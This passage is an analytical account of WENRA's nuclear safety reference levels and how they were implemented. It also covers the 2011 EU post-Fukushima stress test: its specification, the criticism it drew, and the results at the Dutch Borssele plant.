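WENRA also scored each level by the percentage of the 15 rated countries that had adopted it, counting both A and B as adoption. Level F4.3, on the use of mobile equipment in accidents beyond the design basis, received two As, one B and 12 Cs, so its score is (2 + 1) ÷ 15, or 20%. Level E1.1, on the design basis, received 12 As, one B and two Cs, which gives 13 ÷ 15, or 87%.

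The last column below shows the result if only an A counts.

| Level | Subject | A | B | C | Score | A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1.1 | Design basis | 12 | 1 | 2 | 87% | 80% |
| P1.4 | Timely action after a periodic safety review | 4 | 8 | 3 | 80% | 27% |
| E4.2 | Methods of analysis, design basis | 5 | 7 | 3 | 80% | 33% |
| F2.1 | Methods of analysis, more severe accidents | 2 | 6 | 7 | 53% | 13% |
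| F4.7 | Independent means of heat removal | 2 | 2 | 11 | 27% | 13% |
| F4.3 | Mobile equipment | 2 | 1 | 12 | 20% | 13% |

Counting Bs as adopted makes little difference for E1.1 and F4.3. For F2.1, about half the countries had adopted the level if Bs count, but only two if they don't. Across all 101 levels, the charts show 535 As, 267 Bs and 713 Cs, so about 53% of the ratings counted as adopted, but only 35% were As. (The report is slightly inconsistent, as this total of As and Bs is seven higher than in its country figures.) In the first round, Bs made up only 4% of the ratings for rules.

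Counting a B as adopted is consistent with WENRA's definition of harmonization, which does not require identical texts. Readers have to trust the panels' judgement, however, because WENRA published the countries' plans for their Cs but not the reasons for their Bs.

Some of the lowest scores were for levels that dealt with what had gone wrong at Fukushima. Only two countries had adopted the levels on procedures for accidents that affect a reactor and its spent fuel store, or several installations, at once. Three had adopted the level on staff and equipment shared between reactors, and four had adopted F4.7, on heat removal. This was more than four years after the accident, but the levels were only 13 months old, which is a short time for making law.

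A regulator could also score low on a level it applied in practice. Spain had a C for T4.2, which covers the severity of the natural hazards a plant must withstand. The Spanish regulator reported that it applied the level in full, but its published rules contained neither the target frequency nor the minimum ground acceleration.

### The United Kingdom and the word "timely"

British law sets general goals and leaves much of the detail to individual cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to start by showing that they follow "relevant good practice". In one of its guides for inspectors, ONR named the WENRA levels as relevant good practice. It argued that this single reference adopted all the levels, because an operator that failed to follow them could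 face enforcement.

The working group agreed that such a guide qualified as a formally issued recommendation, but several members questioned whether one reference was enough. Other ONR guides still cited older versions of the levels. Some members also argued that writing a level into national rules makes a regulator work out what that level means within its own system. ONR replied that its inspectors did this later, when they assessed an operator's case for the safety of its plant. ONR added a warning to the outdated guides and proposed to update them by the end of 2017.

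The UK's self-assessment contained no national text that the reviewers could compare with each level, so they could not assign letters. They accepted that the UK considered the levels implemented, but did not confirm this level by level. The British method lets a revised level take effect without years of drafting, but it leaves interpretation to inspectors, whose decisions the check did not cover. The check therefore revealed least about the UK, the only country that had declared its rules complete in both 2010 and 2015.

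Inspectors' decisions also mattered for the three revised levels that used the word "timely". Several countries objected that the word was too vague to use easily in a regulation, and some said their rules implied the duty without setting a deadline. The working group acknowledged that regulators usually ensure timely action through enforcement. Of the 45 ratings for these three levels, 21 were Bs and only 11 were As. A separate WENRA group was already writing guidance on how quickly operators should make safety improvements, a question the EU's nuclear safety directive had also raised.

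The plenary also settled other points of interpretation. For example, it decided that a general national rule on safety margins could satisfy a level that required margins against a particular hazard. Decisions like this made later ratings more consistent and helped the regulators find levels that needed clearer wording.

### From the 2017 target to January 2026

WENRA's *Status of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) shows how far countries had implemented the levels by 1 January 2018, just after the target year ended. This time, countries reported on all 342 levels, without a new peer review. They could count a level as implemented only if they had published the corresponding rule or recommendation. Drafts did not count, even those awaiting only government approval.

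Three of the 17 reporting countries had no levels outstanding. The others had between three and 123 each, for a total of 660, or 11% of all the levels the countries had to adopt. Lithuania had 64 of these, though only 30 were still relevant to its closed plant. WENRA stated that most members "have completed or are close to completing" the work, which is true only if a country with about 30 missing levels counts as close. As in 2010, the members had made progress, but most had missed their deadline.

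WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026) gives the latest figures for 16 countries, measured against the current set of 362 levels. On 1 January 2026, five countries had no levels outstanding, seven had between one and eight, and the other four had 13, 23, 25 and 60. The total outstanding was 147, or 2.5% of all the countries' levels combined.

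These figures are self-reported, and WENRA calls them preliminary because the working group has not finished benchmarking them. WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2025) carried the same caveat a year earlier. The 12% reduction in 2016 is a poor guide to how many claims reviewers might reject this time, because that review covered only new and revised levels, and most of the current set is older. Still, so few levels are outstanding that an average of nine rejected claims per country would double the number outstanding.

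National systems would still differ even if every country adopted all the common safety levels. The European Commission (2022) found that the scope and detail of nuclear safety frameworks varied significantly between EU member states. This is consistent with WENRA's figures, because the Commission's comparison included countries without nuclear installations and WENRA never sought identical legal systems. An operator or a member of the public therefore cannot assume that a rule in one country has a close counterpart in another.

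### Checking the plants

The annual figures cover only rules, and they count a level as adopted even if the operator still has years to comply. In 2017, WENRA therefore asked the working group to examine practice at the plants. The group chose ten levels from Issue F, which covers accidents beyond the design basis, mainly because of their bearing on early and large radioactive releases. These levels cover topics such as containment pressure, hydrogen, control rooms and power supplies. The group ran a pilot study in 2019, began the benchmarking in May 2020 and published the results in November 2023.

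Each country described the technical solutions at a representative sample of its plants. Regulators from other countries asked whether the description was detailed enough and whether the equipment would meet the purpose of the safety level. Japan also took part, and Canada supplied some information. Ukraine could not contribute after February 2022.

According to WENRA (2023), all participating countries had implemented five of the ten levels. For each of the other five, one or two countries had done so only partially:

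- Hungary was still completing an independent water source for cooling the containment and diesel generators that could withstand extreme natural events.
- Bulgaria and Czechia were installing means to cool molten fuel beneath the reactor vessel, and Czechia was also adding equipment to control containment pressure.
- The Netherlands was reassessing whether staff could work in a control room during an accident beyond the design basis.
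- Ukraine was still examining whether equipment that lowers reactor pressure would work in superheated steam.

All the pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in Europe, had devices that remove hydrogen from the containment without needing power. Many of the measures in the survey predated the 2014 levels, so WENRA cannot credit them to its revision.

The group did not examine some of the levels that had scored worst in the review of national rules. These included the levels on mobile equipment, staff and equipment shared between reactors, a site's ability to manage without outside help, and independent heat removal. The group also did not check whether the equipment had enough capacity for every accident it might have to handle. The almost complete result on ten levels therefore cannot be applied to Issue F as a whole.

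WENRA states that nobody verified the situation at the plants for this exercise. WENRA (2019) explained in the pilot study that the entries reflected the national authority's position. The authority's position is better evidence than an operator's assurance, because the authority has inspectors on site and its answers had to satisfy engineers who oversee similar reactors. But if a national regulator had misjudged a plant, the engineers reviewing its answers would have relied on the same mistake.

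None of these checks measured how safe the plants were. Plants in two countries could both satisfy F4.7 and still have very different flood margins, because each national regulator decides how severe a flood the heat-removal system must survive. Comparing those margins would require operators to establish how high the water could rise at each site before cooling failed. European regulators asked for such assessments in the 2011 stress tests.

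## How the stress test was specified

WENRA's members started work on the stress test before any government had formally asked for one. They met on 22 and 23 March 2011, less than two weeks after the tsunami, and set up a task force to define a "stress test" in technical terms, according to the *WENRA statement on the Fukushima accident* (2011) from ASN, then France's nuclear regulator. The anti-nuclear group WISE recounts that Austria's environment minister had already proposed testing all the EU's reactors, but without a concrete method.

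On 24 and 25 March, the European Council asked ENSREG and the Commission to work out a "comprehensive and transparent risk and safety assessment" of every nuclear plant in the EU. It wanted independent national authorities to carry out the assessments, experts from other countries to review them, and the authorities to publish the results. It planned to consider the first findings by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reproduces the mandate, which named WENRA as a source of expertise, so the task force's early start was useful.

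### From the April draft to the agreement of 24 May

A WENRA working group under Olivier Gupta, ASN's deputy director-general, met on 5 and 6 April to prepare the text, according to ASN's *Preparation of specifications for the French audit and European stress tests* (2011). On 21 April, WENRA sent ENSREG a 13-page proposal, *"Stress tests" specifications* (2011), and published it. The public had until 5 May to comment.

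Most of the argument in May was about which causes of an accident the test should cover. Günther Oettinger, the EU's energy commissioner, wanted operators to consider every possibility, including terrorism, cyberattacks and aircraft crashes. France and the United Kingdom wanted to limit the test to natural disasters, and argued that an assessment with published results was the wrong place to examine terrorism. This account is from *欧州委員会、原子力発電所のストレステストの仕様を協議* (2011) by JEPIC, a Japanese power-industry information centre. Yannick Jadot, a Green member of the European Parliament, accused London and Paris of "intensive lobbying" to strip down the test, according to AFP's *EU nuclear safety sweep accused of soft-pedalling* (2011).

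ENSREG met on 12 May and issued a declaration the next day. Its chairman, Andrej Stritar, claimed only "a fair degree of agreement", Nuclear Engineering International reported. ASN (2011) later wrote that the regulators had agreed at this meeting and that the Commission had then "rallied" to their position, but the Commission spoke of disagreement among member countries. According to Energia.gr's *EU Nuclear Stress Tests Plan Blocked, Talks Continue* (2011), a proposal failed on 18 May, and Austria's environment minister, Niki Berlakovich, warned against "white-washing" the industry. ENSREG and the Commission reached consensus on 24 May, ten and a half weeks after the accident and two months after the Council's request. The test officially began on 1 June.

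The table compares WENRA's proposal with the final agreement.

| | WENRA draft, April 2011 | Agreement, May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' final reports | 15 September | 31 October |
| Regulators' reports | About two months later | 31 December |
| Review by other countries | "Interactions" between regulators, details left open | Formal peer review, ending in April 2012 |
| Causes of an accident | Natural events; the analysis of lost safety functions also relevant to other causes, such as malevolent acts | Natural events; the consequences of any event |
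| Prevention of attacks | Not covered | Separate group of member states |
| Off-site emergency services | Not covered | Not covered |

According to ASN, ENSREG's main additions concerned the timetable, peer review and transparency. Belgium's regulator, FANC, issued its own version four days after the declaration. *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011) appears to follow ENSREG's text on these matters. It required progress reports from operators by 15 August and from the regulator by 15 September, so that the European Council could still discuss first findings in December, although the final reports would arrive later than WENRA had planned.

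The technical method changed much less. Even the compromise on causes was close to what WENRA had written in April. Under that compromise, operators should study the consequences of any event but not how to prevent an attack. The weeks of negotiation mostly determined who would deal with security and how the Commission could describe the result.

### Assuming the loss

WENRA called the stress test a "targeted reassessment" of safety margins. Operators had to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss", and that the measures for managing the resulting situation progressively failed too. At each step they had to work out how the plant would respond, how long it would hold and where its cliff edges lay.

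A hypothetical coastal plant has defences against a 5 m flood, but at 5.6 m water enters the switchgear room and disables the emergency generators. The margin is 0.6 m, and 5.6 m is a cliff edge. Once the generators fail, the batteries last eight hours, and severe fuel damage becomes unavoidable four hours after they run out, so workers have 12 hours to connect another source of power. A watertight door would move the first cliff edge. A mobile generator on high ground, with a connection point workers can reach, would deal with the second, when the batteries run out. The operator can work all this out without knowing how often the sea reaches 5.6 m.

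WENRA's draft also fixed the starting conditions. Operators had to describe the plant as it stood on 30 June 2011, in the least favourable operating state its rules allowed. They had to assume that the event affected every reactor and spent fuel store on the site at once, and to allow for damage to the surrounding area. FANC relaxed the assumption about simultaneous accidents where a common cause was not reasonable, but it required operators to assume that no heavy equipment could arrive by road, rail or water for 72 hours, and no light portable equipment for 24 hours.

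The operators wrote one report for each site on the test's three topics. WENRA's draft required the following:

| Subject | Losses or conditions to assume | What the operator had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Shaking beyond the design basis | The severity at which severe fuel damage becomes unavoidable, and the severity the containment can withstand |
| Flooding | Water above the design level | The level the plant can withstand without severe fuel damage, which buildings flood first, and what staff could do between warning and flood |
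| Extreme weather | Storms, heavy rain and combinations | Events considered, weak points and cliff edges |
| Loss of power | Off-site supply, then ordinary back-up, then any other back-up | Battery life, time to severe fuel damage, and the time and people needed to connect another source |
| Loss of heat sink | Main heat sink, then the alternate one; also the main one together with a station blackout | Time to fuel damage and the outside help available |
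| Severe accident | Loss of cooling in the reactor or fuel pool, fuel damage, failure of the reactor vessel | Measures at each stage, the time before each cliff edge, and protection of the containment |

Operators also had to state and justify the design basis for earthquakes and floods, and report any known departures from it. For every subject, they had to look for improvements in equipment, procedures or organisation.

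Several requirements for severe accidents came directly from what happened at Fukushima. Operators had to consider hydrogen collecting in buildings outside the containment, instruments that failed, control rooms too radioactive to work in, and interference from neighbouring units. They therefore had to judge whether workers could still use pumps and procedures on a wrecked site without power, rather than just list them.

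Operators also had to mark each document they relied on as validated during licensing, checked only under the company's own quality assurance, or neither. Reviewers could then see whether a claimed margin came from a study the regulator had already accepted or from a calculation nobody outside the company had examined.

### No probabilities and no pass mark

A probabilistic assessment of the same plant also considers how likely the flood is. Suppose water reaches the switchgear room once in 100,000 years on average, and workers then fail to restore power in one case in ten. The sequence leads to fuel damage about once in a million years, so an analyst may give it little attention. That conclusion is only as reliable as the flood estimate. A stress test at Fukushima Daiichi would have shown what a wave as high as TEPCO's trial estimate would do to the plant, even while experts were still debating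 that estimate.

WENRA called the approach "essentially deterministic", but operators could use probabilistic studies to estimate their margins for earthquakes. They also had to explain the return periods behind their design basis, meaning how rarely they expected a flood or earthquake of the chosen size.

The stress test set probability aside, and time to fuel damage alone does not measure risk. A plant that can last ten hours without power may be more dangerous than one that can last two, if it loses power much more often. An operator with 20 possible improvements also cannot tell from the stress test alone which one reduces risk most. The European Commission recognised this in October 2012, when it called for methods and criteria to decide which of the many recommended measures should come first.

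The regulators set no pass mark, such as a minimum number of hours a plant had to withstand without power or a minimum flood margin. WENRA's draft left "any appropriate measures" to each country. A common threshold would have been hard to choose, because a metre of spare height gives different protection on a tidal estuary than on a regulated river. It would also have given operators a reason to argue that their margins were larger instead of looking for cliff edges, and no European body could have closed a plant that failed.

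The name "stress test" gave the public reason to expect a verdict. National regulators later concluded that no plant had to shut down for technical reasons. The Commission reported this conclusion but noted that it had no power to make such an assessment itself. Without a common threshold, outsiders could not check whether regulators in different countries had applied the same standard. An agreed minimum time for surviving a station blackout would have made the national conclusions easier to compare, even if plants that fell short were not ordered to close.

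Countries took part voluntarily, as both ENSREG and the Commission stated. Once a country had joined, its regulator could use its ordinary powers over operators. Countries could also go beyond the agreement. ASN, for example, applied its assessments to all French nuclear facilities and included subcontracting and human factors.

### Terrorism and aircraft crashes

The European Commission presented the compromise as a success for its own position. Its press release of 25 May, *After Fukushima* (2011), described the tests as comprehensive and claimed that they covered the "effects of airplane crashes and terrorist attacks". On the same day, World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* (2011) reported that the regulators had rejected including terrorism. Both descriptions have a basis in the agreement, which required operators to show how a plant would cope without power,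 even if saboteurs had cut it, but did not require them to show that they could keep saboteurs out.

The member states set up a new Ad Hoc Group on Nuclear Security on 21 July 2011 to deal with protection against attacks. ASN defended handling security separately, arguing that it lay outside the remit of both the safety regulators and the Commission, and that the European Council had not asked in March for it to be covered. The group sent governments a questionnaire, met 11 times and agreed its final report in May 2012. The report listed 32 good practices and discussed subjects such as computer security and deliberate aircraft crashes, but did not examine any individual plant.

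The Council of the European Union's *Report of the Ad hoc Group on Nuclear Security* (2012) admits that coordination with the safety reviewers had limited value, because the reviewers assessed particular plants while the security experts discussed general methods. The safety results also came out only a month before the security group finished. The security group did not assess any plants. Secrecy was a good reason not to publish a plant's weaknesses, but experts could have assessed plants and kept the details classified.

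The omission became more serious after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine had taken part in the 2011 stress tests, which did not require operators to consider how to protect a plant in a war. In a joint letter, two European networks of environmental and nuclear-transparency groups called the omission a "black hole" in the stress tests and asked for new tests covering sabotage, terrorism and acts of war (EEB and NTW, 2022).

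The agreement was less clear about aircraft crashes. A draft of the European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) states that the safety assessments did not explicitly consider a crash as an initiating event, though four countries (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia) had added it. But the Commission wrote in its communication to the Council and Parliament that ENSREG's specification covered the effects of crashes. These statements are compatible only if "effects" means the loss of power and cooling. Analysing those losses is useful after a crash, as ENSREG and the Commission argued in a joint statement in April 2012. But an aircraft can also break through a roof or set fire to a building, and most countries had not asked their operators to examine that.

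### The Greenpeace study and the replies

The most detailed criticism came from Wenisch and Becker (2012), two consultants commissioned by Greenpeace, in *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*. They agreed with setting probability aside, arguing that Fukushima had shown why analysts should exclude an accident only if it is physically impossible. But they complained that the regulators had applied this principle too narrowly. A plant's real margin depends on the condition of its pipes and valves, the quality of its original design and the damage that accompanies a loss of power. Leaving these out tends to make the plant look more robust than it is, and the authorities will then publish the result as reassurance. The consultants concluded that the stress test "is not a safety assessment of the European nuclear power plants".

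This description is correct and close to WENRA's own word, "targeted". It is more damaging to the Commission, which had told the public that the tests were comprehensive. The Green group in the European Parliament had warned on 5 May 2011, in Greens/EFA's *"Stress test" specifications proposal by the WENRA Task Force* (2011), that the draft would not meet the goal set by the European Council, and it was right under the plain meaning of "comprehensive".

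The consultants Wenisch and Becker studied 30 reactors at 12 sites, with an average age of 28 years, and objected that the stress test assumed all equipment was in place and without fault. WENRA had already answered in its draft that national authorities dealt with other safety issues in other reviews. Operators also had to report known deviations and their consequences for safety, so Wenisch and Becker somewhat overstated their case. But operators could report only the defects they knew about, and Electrabel found the flaw indications in the pressure vessel of Doel 3, at one of the 12 sites, only after the stress test's reviewers had finished. European regulators did not examine ageing together until 2017. The criticism therefore stands, although nobody could have properly inspected every ageing component in a few months.

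The consultants also complained that the test did not compare old reactors with modern safety objectives. The regulators had good reason to leave this to periodic safety reviews, since it would have required a full reassessment of each plant. The consultants were also concerned about power uprates, which make a reactor produce more heat and so shorten the time available to respond in an accident. This is a weaker criticism of the test, because operators had to assess plants as they were running, so their calculated times should have reflected any increase in power.

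Wenisch and Becker overstate the problem when they say the test examined accidents "only under ideal preconditions". WENRA's draft required operators to allow for the probable damage from the initiating event, and to consider destroyed roads and failed instruments in a severe accident. Their best evidence is the Czech national report, which analysed a station blackout on the assumption that no earthquake, fire or flood had occurred and that everything else worked. The draft did not support that assumption, but the mistake was easy to make. Because the method treated the cause of a blackout as irrelevant, an analyst could easily leave out the damage that cause would do, such as flooded rooms.

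The study named Doel 1 and 2, and Almaraz in Spain, as plants whose reactor buildings were not robust enough to protect the reactor from a light aircraft crash. The consultants have the stronger argument on this point, because ENSREG's reply concerns loss of power and cooling, not the strength of buildings.

WENRA explicitly excluded the off-site work of fire brigades, police and health services to protect the public. ENSREG's reviewers said the subject was outside their mandate, but acknowledged strong public demand for European action. The exclusion was convenient because nuclear regulators cannot give orders to the national, regional and local authorities that share responsibility for this work. But it was a large omission after the evacuations in Japan. In the EU, 47 plants each had more than 100,000 people living within 30 km. The Commission announced a separate study of emergency arrangements,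 with results due by the end of 2013, but this was much less than a test of those arrangements.

Wenisch and Becker noted that, at a public meeting on 8 May 2012, the authorities gave no information on the security track and had released no report. The group published its unclassified report at the end of that month. This addressed the complaint that nothing had been released, but did not resolve the complaint about substance.

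### What the speed depended on

ASN credited the quick agreement to the existing network of regulators and its record of cooperation. This seems plausible, since WENRA's members had spent a decade comparing their rules and so already had a common vocabulary and knew whom to put on a task force. They could also leave the work at the plants to the operators. France acted before the text was final. In a resolution of 5 May, ASN (2011) cited WENRA's draft and called for national assessments to be as consistent as possible with the European ones.

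The limits of the agreement also helped. Governments that would have fought over a common pass mark or a transfer of powers to Brussels could accept a voluntary assessment whose consequences would be decided nationally. Moving security elsewhere removed the last major obstacle, with the drawback described above. The regulators also left some of the procedure until later, agreeing on the detailed rules for peer review only on 11 October 2011, when operators had less than three weeks left to finish their reports.

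The short timetable most weakened the estimates of safety margins that the test was meant to produce. To meet it, WENRA let operators rely on existing studies and engineering judgement, and warned that some studies might not be available for events beyond the design basis. Wenisch and Becker objected that the margins claimed for earthquakes rested mostly on such judgement, and the authorities largely agreed. The Commission's draft summary found that a few countries had calculated their margins for earthquakes and floods up to the cliff edge, while most had only asserted that the margins were sufficient. ENSREG's reviewers also found the assessments inconsistent. WENRA had not even asked operators how severe an extreme weather event their plants could survive.

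The deadline did less harm to the answers on power and cooling than to those on natural hazards. An operator can calculate how long its batteries last from what it already knows about its equipment, whereas a new study of the worst credible earthquake may take years. A longer timetable would have improved the figures for natural hazards but delayed the discovery of short battery lives and missing connection points, which operators could start to correct at once.

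## What operators and regulators assessed, and what they found

The Borssele plant in the Netherlands shows how an operator and a regulator carried out the first two steps of the stress test. Its single pressurised-water reactor started commercial operation in 1973, produces 485 MW and stands directly behind a dyke on the Westerschelde, an estuary open to the North Sea. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture & Innovation's *Netherlands’ National Report on the post-Fukushima stress test* (2011) gives the main results of the operator, EPZ, in hours and metres, and the regulator's opinion of them.

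EPZ had from June to October 2011 to complete its stress test. The *Dutch progress report* records that the ministry requested the test by letter and, after a decision in parliament, also asked for tests of the research reactors at Petten and Delft. The government wanted EPZ to consider man-made causes of an accident as well as natural ones. In its *Licensee Progress Report* (2011), dated 15 August, EPZ was confident it could finish by 31 October, and it submitted the test report that day.

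The ministry and the national nuclear inspectorate then had two months for their review, and drew on staff from several other ministries and on GRS, a German technical organisation. They questioned EPZ, visited the site and compared EPZ's claims with their own files. They probably had little time to recalculate anything. They judged EPZ's information on earthquakes and floods "plausible" and listed what needed further study. They endorsed most of EPZ's proposed improvements in principle, but wanted to know how effective each would be before EPZ installed it.

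### Hours without power

EPZ assessed what would happen if Borssele lost its power supplies one after another. The plant has two emergency grids, each with its own diesel generators. The generators for grid 2 are in a bunkered building that can withstand floods, earthquakes and explosions.

| Supply | Time to start or connect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid 1, three diesel generators | Seconds | About 79 hours each for two of them, 25 hours for the third |
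| Grid 2, two diesel generators | Seconds | 72 hours |
| Emergency diesels of the coal-fired station | 30 minutes if urgent | About 9 hours |
| Mobile generator on the site | 6 hours once a truck is there | Limited by the fuel on board |
| Generator from Rotterdam | About 8 hours | Depends on refuelling |
| Main 220-volt batteries | Immediate | 2.8 hours, or 5.7 hours with one pump switched off |

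The site held at least 245 cubic metres of diesel fuel, enough to run one of grid 2's generators for about 1,300 hours, or 54 days. But the fuel was in several tanks, and EPZ had neither dedicated equipment nor a procedure for moving it between them, so staff would have had to improvise. EPZ proposed a way of transferring the fuel, which could extend the power supply from three days to several weeks.

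Staff needed two hours to move the mobile generator and four to connect it, but the main batteries lasted at most 5.7 hours. They would last that long only if staff switched off the turbine's oil pump, which would damage the turbine, and the regulator asked for clear criteria for that decision. EPZ proposed cutting the connection time to two hours. If moving the generator still took two hours, it would then be ready before the batteries ran out, provided staff had switched off the pump. However, the truck needed to move it had to come from an outside company, and the test assumed that not even light equipment could reach the site for 24 hours, so a faster connection would be of little use unless a truck was already there. The regulator also raised the reliance on outside help and asked EPZ to study independent ways of recharging the batteries.

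Batteries do not supply water to the core, so how long they last is a separate figure from the time before the fuel overheats, which varies greatly between reactors. ENSREG's reviewers used "core heat-up" to mean the point at which the fuel's cladding may first be damaged, which comes before melting. They found that in a station blackout without countermeasures, core heat-up would typically occur after about one to four hours in a large pressurised-water reactor, about ten hours in a small one and more than ten in an advanced gas-cooled reactor. The shortest times were 30–40 minutes, at Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden. The European Commission explains that the core cooling systems of these boiling-water reactors ran on electricity.

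A reactor is not necessarily safer when shut down. If workers have opened a pressurised-water reactor for refuelling a few days after shutdown, its fuel can overheat within one to three hours of a blackout. For part of this period they also lower the water level in the cooling circuit, which leaves less water to absorb heat. Borssele had procedures for a blackout in this state, but staff did not practise them regularly, and EPZ proposed training.

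The European results show which equipment lengthens which interval:

| Interval | Typical time | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries run down | 1–3 hours | Switching off less important equipment (up to 20 hours at some plants); small generators for recharging |
| Core of a large pressurised-water reactor overheats | 1–4 hours | Diesel-driven pumps that feed the steam generators (more than 72 hours, or 8–10 days with fire-water pumps) |
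| Water in a spent fuel pool falls below the top of the fuel | 7–9 hours with the whole core unloaded into it | A connection for refilling the pool |
| Emergency generators run out of fuel | 72 hours to 8 days | Transfer of fuel and lubricating oil between tanks; deliveries |

Larger batteries alone would therefore not delay core damage at a plant with no working pump. They can still matter a great deal, because workers may need battery power to open a valve before a mobile pump can deliver water.

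If cooling failed at Borssele, the water in the spent fuel pool could absorb the fuel's heat for about a day with the reactor running, or for at least six hours with the whole core unloaded into the pool. Evaporation would then remove the heat as long as someone replaced the water. The pool is inside the containment, where steam or radiation might keep workers out during an accident, so EPZ proposed a way to refill it from outside.

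### Losing the cooling water

EPZ next assumed that the plant could no longer draw cooling water from the Westerschelde, a loss within its design basis. Staff could release steam into the air while adding water to the steam generators. One tank would last about three hours, a further supply of purified water about 15 hours, and the bunkered backup system about 60 hours. Eight deep wells could take over within 13 hours, and six of them would be enough.

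If the wells also failed, how long the water lasted depended on how staff removed the heat. Once the reactor had cooled down far enough, they would normally switch from boiling water off to circulating it. Circulation uses about six times as much water when the source is a tank, because a litre of water absorbs much more heat when it evaporates than when it only warms up. The 1,200 cubic metres in the fire-extinguishing system would last six or seven hours during circulation, and less if the water also had to cool the spent fuel pool. If staff kept boiling water off instead, the site's stocks would last more than 14 days.

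The regulator noted that many of these arrangements depended on the fire-extinguishing system, and advised checking whether it had the right safety classification for that role. The concern was sensible because the firefighting equipment in several buildings was not qualified for the design-basis earthquake, so an earthquake that destroyed the water intake might also damage the system meant to replace it.

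Across Europe, losing cooling water proved less urgent than losing power. The European Commission reported that losing both the main and the alternate heat sink would cause no cliff edge at any plant. Plants typically had enough cooling options for 72 hours, but only if they still had electricity.

### A flood at Borssele, step by step

Borssele's designers originally protected the plant against water 5 m above NAP (the Dutch reference level, close to mean sea level). They probably based this on the storm surge of February 1953, which reached 4.7 m. Later modifications raised the design-basis flood to 7.3 m, including waves. The table assumes that the dykes, 7.75 m and 9.4 m high, have failed or water is flowing over them.

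| Water level | What happens at the plant |
|---|---|
| 3.05 m | Staff start the flood procedure |
| 5 m | Above this level the mobile generator is unusable, and waves can enter the cooling-air openings of some transformers |
| 6.7 m | Water reaches the floor that holds much of grid 1's equipment; the main control room may stop working |
| 7.3 m | The plant relies on its bunkered backup systems, and staff must expect to lose contact with the outside |
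| About 8.3 m | Preventing core damage becomes difficult |

A small difference between buildings changes how high a flood the transformers of grid 1 can withstand. Two transformers stand at 6.7 m. The first is in a building with air openings at 5 m, so waves outside can raise the water inside. The second is in a building without such openings, so only the still-water level matters. If the still water is at 5.5 m and waves add a metre, both stay dry. If the still water is at 6 m, the same waves bring the water to 7 m and the first transformer fails. The second works until the still water reaches 6.7 m.

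In the design-basis flood, the still water level is 6.29 m and waves reach 7.29 m. The exposed transformer would therefore fail in a flood the plant is designed to survive, while the sheltered one would have about 0.4 m to spare. That failure would not breach the design basis, because the bunkered grid 2 could still supply the equipment needed for a safe shutdown. But the operator would lose a layer of defence well below the water level at which core damage becomes hard to prevent.

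EPZ put its margin above the design-basis flood at about 1 m, and estimated that the still-water level underlying its design would occur only once in a million years. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture & Innovation accepted the margin within EPZ's model, but objected that nobody knew the effects of such rare floods in much detail. Dutch law required the dykes to withstand only a one-in-4,000-year event. The regulator demanded a new study of the greatest threat the sea could pose, how a dyke could fail, how that would affect the plant and how the plant could be protected. The list of failing components remains useful whatever that study finds.

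Few countries produced such a list, although ENSREG had asked operators to raise the assumed flood in steps. Many argued that a flood beyond the design basis was too improbable to study, an argument the specification was meant to exclude. The reviewers accepted it only where local geography made such a flood practically impossible. Even some countries that skipped the calculation found useful improvements, such as raising the openings into protected rooms, which suggests that the missing studies would have been worthwhile.

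### The one-in-10,000-years design level

The reviewers compared the earthquake and flood levels that plants were designed to withstand with a level that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year, a benchmark WENRA later wrote into Issue T. Over the decades a plant runs, the chance of at least one such event is higher than the annual figure.

The probability that a site gets through one year without exceeding the level is 0.9999. Over 40 years it is 0.9999⁴⁰, or about 0.996, which leaves a 0.4% chance of at least one exceedance. A regulator responsible for one plant can regard such an event as remote. But fifty independent sites over 40 years give 2,000 site-years, so the chance of at least one exceedance somewhere in Europe is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%.

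| Yearly probability | Chance at one site over 40 years | Where the level appeared in the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | Design basis in most countries |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1.0% | Legal standard for the dykes at Borssele |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | Design earthquake in Romania |
| 1 in 400 | 9.5% | Existing flood protection at Tihange, Belgium |

These percentages are illustrative. They cover one hazard, but a plant that meets the benchmark for both floods and earthquakes could face either one above its design level. Sites are also not independent, since a storm surge or a river flood can affect several at once. That makes it less likely that a hazard will exceed the design level at one or more sites, but more likely that it will do so at several together. A plant may also have a margin above its design level. The European Commission reports that the equipment needed for a safe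 shutdown in Romania had passed a screening at 0.4 g, which corresponded to an earthquake expected once in 20,000 years.

The benchmark also depends on engineers being able to calculate how severe such rare events would be. France disputed this for floods, arguing that nobody could estimate the one-in-10,000-years level with enough confidence, except in special conditions such as small river basins. Instead, it extrapolated to the one-in-1,000-years level and added a margin or a combination of events. This is a reasonable way to deal with poor data, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much protection the addition provides. The reviewers recommended that France compare its method with those of other countries. Belgium planned to protect Tihange against the one-in-10,000-years flood.

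### How much shaking a plant can take

Borssele's original designers specified no design earthquake because earthquakes are rare in the area. EPZ later defined one by taking the strongest shaking recorded there, from a 1938 earthquake near Tournai in Belgium, and adding one step on the intensity scale. This gave a ground acceleration of 0.6 m/s² (about 0.06 g) at the surface and slightly under 0.08 g at the base of the foundations.

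To estimate the margin, engineers find the acceleration at which they are 95% confident that each component has less than a 5% probability of failing. They then combine these values. Suppose that either of two systems can cool a reactor. One has a pump that withstands 0.15 g and a tank that withstands 0.3 g, so the system withstands only 0.15 g. The weakest part of the other withstands 0.2 g, so the plant can rely on that system for cooling up to 0.2 g. Strengthening that part would raise the plant's limit, but strengthening the first system's tank would not.

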